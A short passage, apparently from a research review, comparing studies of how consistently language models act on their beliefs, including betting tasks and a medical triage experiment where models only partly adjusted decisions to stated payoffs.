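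The experiments gave different results on how much more consistent capable models are. Pal and colleagues ran three sets of tests, which also covered using a search tool and responding to a user's challenge. Models that performed better on a task were only moderately more consistent, and whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy made even less difference. Smolin and Wilder found a much clearer improvement from weak models to strong ones. Their strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, is considerably newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their bets did not require a model to compare its forecast with a market price.

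Smolin and Wilder's stated payoffs were also easy to accept because they agreed with ordinary medical priorities. Missing a case of kidney disease was always worse than an unnecessary screening, by a factor of 2 to 19. In the emergency triage experiment, where the stated payoffs sometimes reversed those priorities, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their decisions only part of the way toward the stated payoffs. A researcher who took those payoffs at face value when inferring credences from the decisions would misjudge what even these capable models believed.
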